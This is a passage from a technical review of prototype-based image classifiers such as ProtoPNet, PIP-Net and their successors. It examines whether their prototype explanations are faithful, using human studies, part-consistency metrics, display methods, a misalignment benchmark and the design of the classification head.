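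Ma and colleagues tested the explanations on two groups of about 50 people. For each of ten bird photographs, participants saw the best-matching prototypes for the model's two most probable species and had to say which species the model had predicted. The group shown ProtoConcepts explanations was right 62.1% of the time, and the group shown ProtoPNet explanations was right 51.5% of the time. The difference was significant (p = 0.003), and the ProtoPNet group did no better than guessing.

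The improvement is about one more correct answer per ten photographs, and people who saw several patches were still wrong on more than a third of the questions. The study used only ten photographs, and the p-value accounts for differences between people but not between images, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for other photographs.

The ProtoPNet group's 51.5% is far below the 96.0% that Davoodi and colleagues found for the same design. Davoodi and colleagues' participants could add up labelled scores, while those of Ma and colleagues had only the pictures to judge which species matched better, and could not tell.

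### Classifying birds with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek tested how much a prototype's visible content matters to the network by projecting ProtoViT's prototypes onto photographs of cars instead of birds.

They did this in two ways. In the simple method, they assigned the car photographs to bird species at random and projected each prototype onto the nearest patch among the cars assigned to its species. In the more effective method, they replaced each prototype with the nearest patch from any car and then adjusted the classification head. They also tried the second method with photographs of 13 bird species outside the data set. The table gives accuracy on the original 200 species.

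| Encoder | Normal prototypes | Other birds, nearest patch | Cars, random assignment | Cars, nearest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 68.6 | 77.8 |

With the CaiT encoder, using prototypes from cars lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, and prototypes from other birds did no better. The explanations based on car prototypes were absurd. The model classified one bird as a least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

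This works because a classifier can use prototypes as reference points. Suppose someone measures the length and width of three postage stamps and calculates how far a leaf's measurements are from each stamp's. The three distances determine the leaf's length and width exactly, as long as the stamps do not lie on one line when length is plotted against width. A classifier could identify the leaf's species from these distances, although no stamp looks like a leaf. Similarly, 2,000 similarity scores can contain a great deal of information about a bird's latent vectors, whatever the prototypes show. The classification head only has to learn which combinations of scores go with which species.

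The results for random assignment show that the choice of reference points still matters. A prototype that could move only to the nearest of a few cars usually moved further than one that could choose from all the cars, and accuracy fell. Accuracy depended mainly on how close the new vector was to the old one. Whether the new vector came from a bird made little difference, except with the smallest encoder.

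The prototypes may still have had something visible in common with the birds. In Baniecki and Biecek's examples, blue birds often matched blue car parts, and one prototype linked orange plumage with orange paint. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that the network may have been comparing colours, but warn that such readings are guesses by the viewer. The experiment therefore shows that prototypes can work without sharing a body part, or even a kind of object, with the input, but not that they share nothing people could recognise.

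An obvious defence of ordinary prototype networks is that their prototypes come from birds of the right species rather than cars, and that the encoder was trained together with them. A match between two birds' heads may well rest on what a viewer would notice, and replacing the prototypes in one model doesn't tell us whether a particular match in another model does.

However, the experiment undermines two common arguments for trusting such a match: that the network is accurate, and that its prototypes are real image patches. Both are also true of the network with car prototypes. Using car prototypes also removes a source of false reassurance, because when every prototype is a bird part, any match looks at least roughly sensible, whatever the encoder has measured.

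Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The car experiment alone can't support a conclusion that strong, because it doesn't show how many matches in an ordinary network are based on a visible likeness. In the human studies, which address this more directly, people found fewer than half of the matches similar.

### Training prototypes on altered views

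Nauta and colleagues trace the problem to the class labels. The cluster cost in ProtoPNet's training assumes that images of one class share the same parts. Their example is a set of cartoon pictures in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network could learn to classify these pictures with a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, because the class labels don't require it to distinguish the two. This is especially likely if the network has few prototypes.

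Their network, PIP-Net, therefore first learns its prototypes without class labels. According to the *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), the program shifts, rotates or shears a training image, then makes two copies. It randomly changes properties such as brightness, contrast, sharpness or hue in each copy and crops it slightly. A patch at a given position shows roughly the same part of the object in both copies, and people would still consider the two versions similar. Training rewards the network for assigning both patches to the same prototype.

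PIP-Net's softmax makes a patch's scores for all the prototypes add up to 1. The *alignment loss* multiplies the two copies' scores for each prototype, adds up the products and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. The examples below use two prototypes.

| Scores in first copy | Scores in second copy | Sum of products | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.20 |
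| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The loss is high if the copies disagree or if they agree on an even split between prototypes. Training therefore pushes each patch towards a single prototype, which makes the scores easier to read than if a prototype were "50% present".

A network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype. A second loss prevents this by requiring each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of training images. After ten rounds of this pretraining, PIP-Net trains for another 60 rounds with class labels, still using both losses.

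With this method, two versions of a patch that look the same to people should get similar scores, at least for the kinds of alteration used in training. The method is less effective at preventing similar scores for patches that look different to people, because the alignment loss compares a patch only with an altered copy of itself. It never compares a sun with a dog, so it doesn't penalize a prototype that responds reliably to both. Requiring the model to use every prototype makes such mixed prototypes less likely but does not rule them out.

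A single prototype can mix features that look different to people. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a PIP-Net prototype that combines throats and heads of different colours, and says that users often come across prototypes without a clear concept.

### Measuring whether a prototype keeps to one part

Human studies are slow, so researchers also use automatic measures based on the bird photographs, in which annotators have marked 15 body parts. Nauta and colleagues use *purity*, which measures how often the patches that best match a prototype show the same part. They conclude that PIP-Net's prototypes correspond to real object parts and that patches with similar latent representations also look similar to people.

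Carretero and colleagues compared seven networks in 2026 on two related measures. *Consistency* is high if a prototype keeps matching the same body part across test images of its class. *Stability* is high if it still matches that part after random noise is added to the image. Both measures are scored out of 100, and some of the scores come from earlier publications.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
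|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

PIP-Net has the highest stability, as expected given that it was trained on altered copies. Its consistency is well above ProtoPNet's, but a score of 49.8 doesn't fit well with the claim that the gap has closed. LucidPPN has the highest consistency, and Carretero and colleagues think this may be partly because it was trained using outlines of object parts from a separate model. If so, LucidPPN scores well partly because the measure tests something close to what it was trained to do.

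ProtoTree is near the bottom on both measures, although participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study found 89.6% of its prototypes acceptable. A prototype can show a clear wing and still match heads, tails and backgrounds in other photographs.

Accuracy doesn't predict these scores either. Carretero and colleagues removed from OPAL both the competition between prototypes at each position and the rule that only a prototype's best match counts. Accuracy barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

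A network with high stability could still fail Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Random noise pushes a latent vector in no particular direction, while they searched for the one pattern that would move the match. PIP-Net's score of 89.7 shows only that random noise rarely shifts its prototypes to another part.

Consistency also measures only where a prototype matches. A prototype that always matches the throat gets a perfect score even if it treats red, white and black throats as the same, though a birdwatcher would distinguish them. A prototype that responds to red feathers anywhere on the body would score badly, although most people would understand it immediately.

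## Whether the highlighted region is what the unit responded to

Comparing two image patches only makes sense if they are the patches whose vectors the network compared. Prototype networks mark these patches with a heatmap or a box, which can mislead in two ways. The prototype may have responded to a compact part of the image, but the display marks the wrong place. A better display method can correct this. Alternatively, the prototype's score may depend on pixels spread across much of the image, in which case no small box can be accurate.

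### From a 7 by 7 grid to a box

ProtoPNet's similarity map has 49 scores and the photograph has 50,176 pixels, so each score corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The program enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, using smooth curves to fill in the values between the 49 scores. It then finds the 5% of pixels with the highest values and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. ProtoTree sets every score except the highest to zero before enlarging the map.

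*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) objects that the smooth heatmap makes non-experts think the network scored every pixel. The rectangle can also be far too large. If two distant cells have nearly equal scores, the top 5% of pixels includes some around both, and the rectangle covers everything between them.

Enlargement also assumes that each cell of the grid describes the matching part of the photograph. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. Its encoder has two layers, and each output copies the value diagonally up and to the left of it. The input is a 3 by 3 image in which only the top left pixel is on. The first layer moves the active value to the centre, and the second, which also shrinks the grid to 2 by 2, moves it to the bottom right. The enlarged map therefore highlights the bottom right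 of the image, although only the top left pixel had any effect. This encoder is contrived, but it proves that a cell's position does not guarantee where its information came from.

### What one cell of the grid depends on

The *receptive field* of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect its vector. In a convolutional encoder, each layer computes its values from small windows, often 3 by 3, of the layer before. Two 3-by-3 layers give a field of 5 by 5 pixels. Some layers also halve the grid, after which each step across the grid covers twice as many pixels. Five 3-by-3 layers that each halve the grid turn 224 by 224 pixels into 7 by 7 cells and give each cell a field of 63 by 63 pixels, almost twice as wide as its 32-pixel square.

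Real encoders have many more layers. On a 14 by 14 grid, each additional layer widens the field by 32 pixels, so seven layers widen it by the full width of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that most encoders in earlier prototype networks have receptive fields that cover, on average, 100% of the image. VGG19 has the smallest field, at about 70%. In a vision transformer, each patch's vector depends on all the other patches, so its field is also the whole image.

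A field of 100% means that every pixel can affect the cell. It doesn't show how much effect each pixel has, and a few may still account for most of the score.

### Tracing the score back to the pixels

*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) replaced enlargement with *prototypical relevance propagation* (PRP), which works backwards through the encoder. PRP assigns a prototype's whole similarity score to the best-matching cell. It then divides the score among the entries of that cell's vector, giving more to entries that are closer to the prototype's corresponding entries. If one entry has a squared difference of 0.01 and another 0.04, the first gets four times as much. Each earlier layer divides what it receives among its inputs according to how much they contributed, until the score reaches the pixels.

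Each step passes on about the total it received, so the pixels' shares add up to roughly the similarity score. But the shares depend on rules the designers chose, and a pixel's share need not equal the effect of changing that pixel. In most layers, the method counts only positive contributions, so it leaves out pixels that lowered the score.

Gautam and colleagues used traffic signs to test whether someone could find a misleading cue in a ProtoPNet and remove it. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images. In the enlarged maps, only two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to include part of the square, so they deleted those two and retrained the last layer. The table gives the percentage of stop signs classified correctly.

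| | With yellow square | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All ten prototypes | 100 | 6.5 |
| Two suspects deleted | 21.6 | 38.2 |
| Last layer retrained | 88.8 | 38.2 |

Deleting the two prototypes seemed to work until retraining gave more weight to the other eight, which evidently also carried information about the square. In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, PRP showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree, while the enlarged maps highlighted wider areas near it.

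The PRP maps corrected the diagnosis, but the network still needed fixing because its prototypes did use the square. Gautam and colleagues therefore propose using the maps to find and remove the contaminated training images.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared display methods by blacking out the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measuring how much of the similarity score remained. A good method should make the score fall quickly. Besides enlargement and PRP, they tested SmoothGrads, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the image.

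A shorter paper from the same year, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, adds a baseline that ranks pixels at random. The table shows the average percentage of the score that remained on test images, for networks with a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Network and images | Enlargement | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71 | 66 | 61 | 93 |
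| ProtoPNet, cars | 88 | 71 | 68 | 94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95 | 82 | 65 | 98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91 | 84 | 71 | 97 |

For ProtoTree, enlargement was barely better than chance at finding the pixels that mattered. It did better for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because those photographs were cropped to the bird, leaving less background to highlight by mistake.

A misplaced box can make a network seem to rely on the background more than it does. With enlargement, 52% of ProtoTree's matched regions in test images lay almost entirely on the background. With PRP, only 0.5% did, so most of the apparent bias came from the display. For ProtoPNet with a VGG19 encoder, the figure fell only from 23% to 17%, so some of its prototypes may really respond to the background.

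Xu-Darme and colleagues also used deletion to estimate how much of the image a prototype depends on. Using PRP to choose which pixels to delete, they removed 80% of the score of an average ProtoPNet prototype with a ResNet-50 encoder by deleting less than 2% of the image, about the area of one grid cell. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, it took about 7%. VGG19 has the smallest theoretical receptive field of the encoders that Carmichael and colleagues list, so the theoretical field is a poor guide to the area a prototype depends on. Deletion finds the pixels that are necessary for a high score, but many others may each contribute a little.

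### Dividing the score with Shapley values

Wolf and colleagues count those small contributions too. They use *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that pixel is added, over every order in which the pixels could be added. Pixels not yet added are set to a neutral baseline.

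Suppose an image has only two regions, a head and a branch. The similarity is 2 with the head alone, 0 with the branch alone or with neither, and 3 with both. Adding the head raises the similarity by 2 if the branch is absent and by 3 if it is present, so the head's value is the average, 2.5. Adding the branch raises it by 0 without the head and by 1 with it, so the branch's value is 0.5. The two values add up to the full similarity of 3, and a region that never changed the similarity would get 0, but enlarged maps guarantee neither property.

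These guarantees hold only for exact Shapley values, and the computation needed doubles with every extra pixel. Wolf and colleagues approximate the values by treating missing pixels as random noise and calculating how its average and spread pass through the encoder. This assumes that the signals inside the network vary independently. The results also depend on the baseline value that stands for a missing pixel. The method requires changes to ProtoPNet itself, such as removing the logarithm from its similarity score, so it explains a slightly different network.

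To compare the two displays, Wolf and colleagues took the training image each prototype came from, whose distance to the prototype is zero. They removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the distance rose. On birds, it rose by 3.72 with Shapley values and by 0.0004 with enlargement. In every experiment, the rise was more than a thousand times larger with Shapley values.

That ratio probably overstates the practical difference. ProtoPNet's usual score falls so steeply near the prototype that a squared distance of 0.03 lowers it by about 60%. Xu-Darme and colleagues, who measured similarity instead of distance, found a much smaller gap on the prototypes' own images. With cropped bird images and ResNet-50, 39% of the score remained after deletion guided by enlargement, 31% after deletion guided by PRP, and 77% after random deletion.

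The Shapley maps themselves are more troubling. Most bird prototypes responded to the body and head together, plus large parts of the background. In a network that detects pneumonia, every prototype included general anatomy such as the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes cover most of the image, so it is a mistake to represent one with a small cropped patch. They concede that their maps are harder to interpret.

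### Changing pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested directly whether pixels outside the box matter. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. A search like Hoffmann and colleagues' then altered only the pixels outside the box to lower that score. They used three measures, in which 0 means no change:

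- *Location change* is 1 minus the area that the old and new boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If a box moves sideways by half its width, the location change is 67%.
- *Activation change* is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls. A fall from 4 to 3 is 25%.
- *Rank change* is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than this one.

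They also propose a two-part training fix. The first part runs each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's marked region blacked out, and penalizes differences between the two similarity maps. The second part covers random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. The table shows results on birds with a ResNet-34 encoder, using the version of the fix that Sacha and colleagues judged best for each network.

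| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, fixed | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| TesNet, fixed | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, fixed | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 → 77.4 |
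| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, fixed | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 → 78.0 |

Without the fix, changing pixels outside the highlighted region lowered ProtoPNet's top score by almost a quarter. The search looks for the worst-case changes, so ordinary changes to the background would probably have less effect.

Activation changes are hard to compare between designs because the designs' scores fall at different rates as a patch gets farther from the prototype. If the squared distance rises from 0.02 to 0.05, ProtoPNet's score falls by 23% and ProtoTree's by only 3%. Rank changes are also hard to compare. ProtoPool has about 200 prototypes and ProtoPNet about 2,000, so fewer prototypes can overtake a given one in ProtoPool.

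The benchmark also cannot distinguish a misplaced box from a prototype that uses the whole image, because altering pixels outside the box lowers the score in both cases. For ProtoTree, the deletion results suggest that misplaced boxes are a large part of the problem.

The fix addresses both causes by training the network to produce the same map from the marked region alone. It greatly reduced ProtoPNet's dependence on outside pixels without lowering accuracy, but barely helped ProtoPool. The double pass adds about 40% to training time. Too strong a penalty can also reduce accuracy. At ten times the chosen strength, ProtoTree's accuracy fell to 72.4%.

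In 2026, Janusz and colleagues ran the benchmark on ProtoQuant and two other recent designs. One of these, InfoDisent, also leaves its encoder frozen.

| Network and encoder | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 11.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 87.9 → 86.2 |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 20.3 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 85.2 → 84.9 |
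| ProtoViT, transformer | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 85.4 → 82.8 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 83.7 → 67.2 |

ProtoQuant's predictions barely changed, though this may be partly because its encoders are newer than the ResNet-34 used in the earlier tests. Its activation figure should also be read with caution because its scores, like PIP-Net's, pass through a softmax, which can hide a weaker match. With the transformer, the box still moved considerably, and Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate display methods.

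InfoDisent's box and score hardly changed, but its accuracy fell by more than 16 percentage points. A user who looked only at the top prototype would have seen a stable explanation while many predictions changed.

### Encoders that cannot use distant pixels

A designer can rule out influence from distant pixels by limiting how much of the image each vector receives. Carmichael and colleagues do this in PixPNet, which uses an encoder with small receptive fields. Their program calculates each cell's exact receptive field and displays it as the box. Pixels outside the box cannot affect the cell's score, whatever the network has learned, but the box does not show which pixels inside it mattered.

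This guarantee need not make the network less accurate than ProtoPNet. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) reports accuracy on birds of 76.7% for PixPNet and 76.1% for ProtoPNet. But PixPNet scored 0.25 on the paper's measure of how well prototypes cover the annotated body parts, while ProtoPNet scored 0.44. The measure requires a prototype's region to cover a fifth of a part, which may count against small regions on large parts such as wings.

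Lin and Wright's own network, DAPL, is about five points more accurate than PixPNet, but it adds an attention layer that mixes information from all positions in the grid, so each vector can again depend on the whole image. One version also penalizes prototypes whose similarity maps are active on the background. This makes the maps fit the bird more tightly, but the penalty only controls which cells match, so a cell on the bird's wing can still carry information about the branch behind it. Accuracy fell when the penalty allowed very little background activity, which Lin and Wright attribute to losing useful context at the bird's edges.

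*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model, which divides an image into objects and parts, to identify about 11 regions in each bird photograph. The program cuts out a rectangle around each region and encodes each rectangle separately, so a prototype's score can depend only on the rectangle it matched. The table gives accuracy for four networks with the same encoder and similar training.

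| Network | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask | 73.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| PIP-Net | 74.4 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 68.6 | 75.2 | 81.9 |
| ProtoPool | 67.7 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

ProtoMask is competitive on animals, even though the other three networks received images already cropped to the object, but it is behind on cars. Meinert and colleagues did not optimize the training procedure for each network, so all four might do better with more tuning. ProtoMask's accuracy also depends on the segmentation model, and fell to 60.1% on birds with a different one.

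The larger drawback is that ProtoMask's prototypes are less likely to keep matching the same body part. ProtoMask scored 6% on this measure, called consistency, while ProtoPNet scored 47%. The segmentation model rarely picks out the same small part in different photographs of a species, so many prototypes match large regions, sometimes the entire bird. The rectangle is then correct, but the user can no longer tell from it which part of the bird mattered.

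## Whether the displayed prototypes account for the prediction

A prototype match may have little to do with the predicted class, even if the prototype and the highlighted region show the same thing and that region produced the similarity score. The classification head combines hundreds or thousands of similarity scores into one score per class, while the user usually sees about ten prototypes. The head's weights determine whether those ten explain the prediction.

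### How weights distort the evidence

A weak match with a large weight can count for more than a strong match with a small weight, as in a radial basis function network. Saralajew and colleagues found signs of this in PIP-Net trained on the bird photographs. Its weights averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so a typical blue jay prototype with a score of 0.62 adds about as much as a typical green jay prototype with a perfect score of 1.

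Those averages alone don't prove that the network favours blue jays. Three prototypes with weights of 14.1 can add at most 42.3, and five with weights of 8.7 can add 43.5, so a species with fewer prototypes may need larger weights. A more direct example is a photograph of a fish crow that PIP-Net classified as a common raven. The prototype with the highest similarity showed feathers and correctly pointed to the crow, but a hooked-beak prototype with a lower similarity and a larger weight decided the result. Saralajew and his co-authors don't report how often this happens.

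Negative weights cause a different problem, but not at ProtoPNet's starting weights, which are 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. If S is the sum of the similarities to a species' own prototypes and T is the sum over all prototypes, that species' score is S − 0.5(T − S), or 1.5S − 0.5T. T is the same for every species, so the negative weights don't yet affect which species scores highest.

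The last stage of training adjusts each weight separately, so negative weights can then affect which species is predicted. Suppose a sparrow-head prototype ends up with a weight of −0.5 for one rival species and 0 for another. A match of 4 then lowers the first rival's score by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. The predicted species may win only because of such deductions, and a display of its own best matches would not show them.

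Duplicate prototypes also count the same evidence more than once. Nauta and colleagues show two nearly identical prototypes from a ProtoPNet, and Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, write that prototypes in such networks usually focus on repetitive concepts. If three copies of a head prototype each score 3, they contribute 9 points, more than the 8 from a rival class's wing and tail prototypes, which score 4 each. The user sees three matches that look like separate pieces of evidence. Duplicates also make removal tests understate the head's contribution, because switching off one copy removes only 3 of the 9 points.

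### Restricting the weights

Designers have tried several restrictions on the weights between prototypes and classes. ProtoPNet only penalizes weights between a prototype and species other than its own, while LucidPPN replaces the learned weights with an average. PIP-Net allows no negative weights and pushes most of the others to zero. Nauta and her co-authors compare the result to a scoring sheet, on which each prototype found in the image can only add points.

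Training with an ordinary softmax does little to remove unnecessary weights. If three classes have totals of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, the softmax already gives the second class a probability of 98.3%, so lowering the other totals barely raises it. PIP-Net therefore replaces each total o with log(o² + 1) during training. This reduces the second class's probability to 85%, which leaves more room to raise it by removing weights that support the other two classes.

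On the birds, PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt encoder kept 495 prototypes, and 99.3% of its weights were zero. For an average image, about ten prototypes had a similarity above 0.1 and a weight for at least one species. Four of these supported the predicted species. A list that short is easy to read, but it leaves out weaker matches. At the blue jay's average weight, a similarity of 0.1 adds 1.4 points, so ten matches of that size would add as much as one perfect match.

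Saralajew and his co-authors argue that non-negative weights aren't enough, because the scores still have no upper limit. They propose replacing the weights with probabilities.

### Evidence from what is absent

Their proposal revises an earlier design. *Classification-by-Components* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a network whose centres, called components, are not tied to any class. For each class, the network learns three probabilities for every component:

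- r⁺, that the component matters and must be present;
- r⁻, that it matters and must be absent;
- r⁰, that it does not matter.

The three add up to 1. The network also computes a detection score d between 0 and 1 for each component, which measures how strongly the component appears in the input. The class score is

p = Σ [r⁺d + r⁻(1 − d)] / Σ (r⁺ + r⁻)

where each sum runs over all components. Evidence from absence is called *negative reasoning*. In one experiment, the designers gave a network only nine components for the ten handwritten digits. Each of the other nine digits got a component of its own, and the network recognised a 1 mainly by its not looking like an 8. Accuracy was about 99.3%, the same as with ten components.

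The division in the formula can produce a high score from almost no evidence. Suppose a class requires component A to be present and component B to be absent, and the input fully meets both requirements. If r⁺ for A and r⁻ for B are both 0.9, the score is 1.8/1.8 = 1. If both are 0.001, the score is 0.002/0.002, which is also 1, although each component has a 99.9% probability of not mattering. The score is still a valid conditional probability of agreement given that the components matter, but a user who sees a score of 100% would not know about that condition.

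The flaw also makes training harder, since many poor settings of the probabilities produce the same output as good ones. Saralajew and his co-authors trained the original design on MNIST digits without an encoder. The version they examined was about 70% accurate. Several of its components were copies of the same zero, and none represented a 4, 5, 8 or 9. The learned probabilities for those four digits were almost identical, so the model was close to guessing among them.

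### The 2025 revision

The revised design drops the option "does not matter". Instead, each class has a set of *priors*, which are weights that add up to 1 across all components. The score becomes

p = Σ b [r d + (1 − r)(1 − d)]

where b is the component's prior for the class and r is the probability that the component must be present. An irrelevant component gets a prior near zero. A component can never contribute more than its prior, so a score near 1 requires agreement on almost everything the class depends on.

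Suppose a network distinguishes crows from ravens using two components with priors of 0.5 each. Crows must have a smooth throat and no hooked beak, while ravens must have a hooked beak and no smooth throat.

| Component | Detection | Contribution to crow | Contribution to raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Smooth throat | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
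| Score | | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The network can use PIP-Net's encoder and similarity scores with only the head changed. The table compares the classification accuracy of three heads on the same type of encoder.

| Head | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net's non-negative weights | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| Revised Classification-by-Components | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Revised, without negative reasoning | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |

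Saralajew and his co-authors credit the improvement over PIP-Net to negative reasoning. But PIP-Net doesn't use negative reasoning either, and it still gets 84.3% on birds. The drop to 28.6% therefore comes from combining the ban on negative reasoning with the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

A small example shows why the combination is damaging. Suppose two species share four features, and only species A has a fifth. A bird with all five features meets every requirement of both species, so both score 1, however the priors are divided among each species' features. Requiring the fifth feature to be absent for species B would lower B's score below 1 and break the tie. PIP-Net can break the tie without negative reasoning, because the fifth feature can add to A's score.

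With a ResNet-50 encoder, the revised network rarely used negative reasoning, yet it scored 83.3% on birds, compared with 82.0% for PIP-Net. Negative reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Saralajew and his co-authors also tested the head without an encoder, on MNIST digits with 20 centres. In the table, "under attack" is the percentage of digits still classified correctly when an attacker can change the image by a distance of up to 1. "Proven" is the percentage for which a proof rules out any successful attack of that size.

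| Model | Accuracy | Under attack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| RBF network, unrestricted weights | 92.2 | 61.9 | – |
| Original Classification-by-Components | 81.8 | 62.0 | – |
| Revised | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| Revised, trained for robustness | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |

The restrictions lowered accuracy by about five percentage points compared with the unrestricted RBF network, but the revised model resisted attacks better. It was proven robust on only 0.2% of the digits, yet it still classified 68.1% correctly under actual attacks, so the low figure reflects a loose proof more than a weak model. The proof is tighter with plain distances than with squared ones. Using plain distances, the version trained for robustness reached 35.0% proven robustness and 83.7% accuracy, compared with 32.4% and 79.5% for GLVQ. When the model has an encoder in front, the proof covers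 only changes in latent space.

### What the probabilities leave unexplained

The revised head makes every contribution easy to read, but a weak match with a large prior can still contribute more than a strong match with a small prior.

Negative reasoning can also give high confidence to inputs far from every centre, where local units would give low confidence, because absences act as a bias. If no components are detected in an input, a class's score equals the total prior it places on absences. A class that places 80% of its prior on absences would give such an input a score of 0.8.

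Absences are also harder to display, because a missing feature has no region to highlight, whereas a user can check a matched beak by looking at the highlighted region. Explaining a prediction by absences works well enough for a simple digit model without an encoder, which recognises an American-style 7 by an upper right corner and the absence of circles. But in a deep network, one of the reasons for classifying a bird as a cardinal was the absence of water in the background, which reflects where people photograph cardinals more than what cardinals look like.

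Saralajew and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot explain why one component in their deep network matters more than another. When they examined the evidence for "raven" in a photograph of a crow, the largest contribution came from a component they could not interpret.

### Same top prototype, different class

Even when the weights are readable, it is unclear how many prototype matches a user must see. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary ProtoPNet that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, and each class score is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to them.

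| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor score** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Royal score** | | | 115 | 115 |

Both images match the royal penguin's beak prototype best, with a similarity of 8. If the display shows only the top prototype, both get the explanation "it has a royal penguin's beak", but the network classifies the second image as an emperor penguin. The explanation is true of both images, so it can't be the full reason for either prediction.

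Soria and her co-authors therefore look for *sufficient* explanations. A set of statements about an image's latent vectors is sufficient if the network assigns the same class to every image for which those statements are true. They call such a set an *abductive latent explanation*. Earlier researchers applied the same idea to pixels, looking for a set that fixes the class whatever the rest of the image contains. Finding such a set of pixels usually requires slow general-purpose provers, and users learn little from the resulting list.

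Their simplest algorithm needs only arithmetic:

1. List the prototype with the highest similarity.
2. Treat the listed similarities as fixed. Every other prototype can have any similarity from 0 up to the lowest one listed.
3. For each rival class, construct the worst case. Set an unlisted prototype to its maximum if it favours the rival over the predicted class, and to 0 otherwise.
4. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, stop. If not, list the prototype with the next highest similarity and repeat from step 2.

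For the first penguin image, the algorithm stops after two prototypes.

| Listed prototypes | Range for the others | Royal score, worst case | Emperor score, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak (8) | 0 to 8 | 120 | 216 |
| Royal beak (8), emperor neck patch (3) | 0 to 3 | 95 | 81 |

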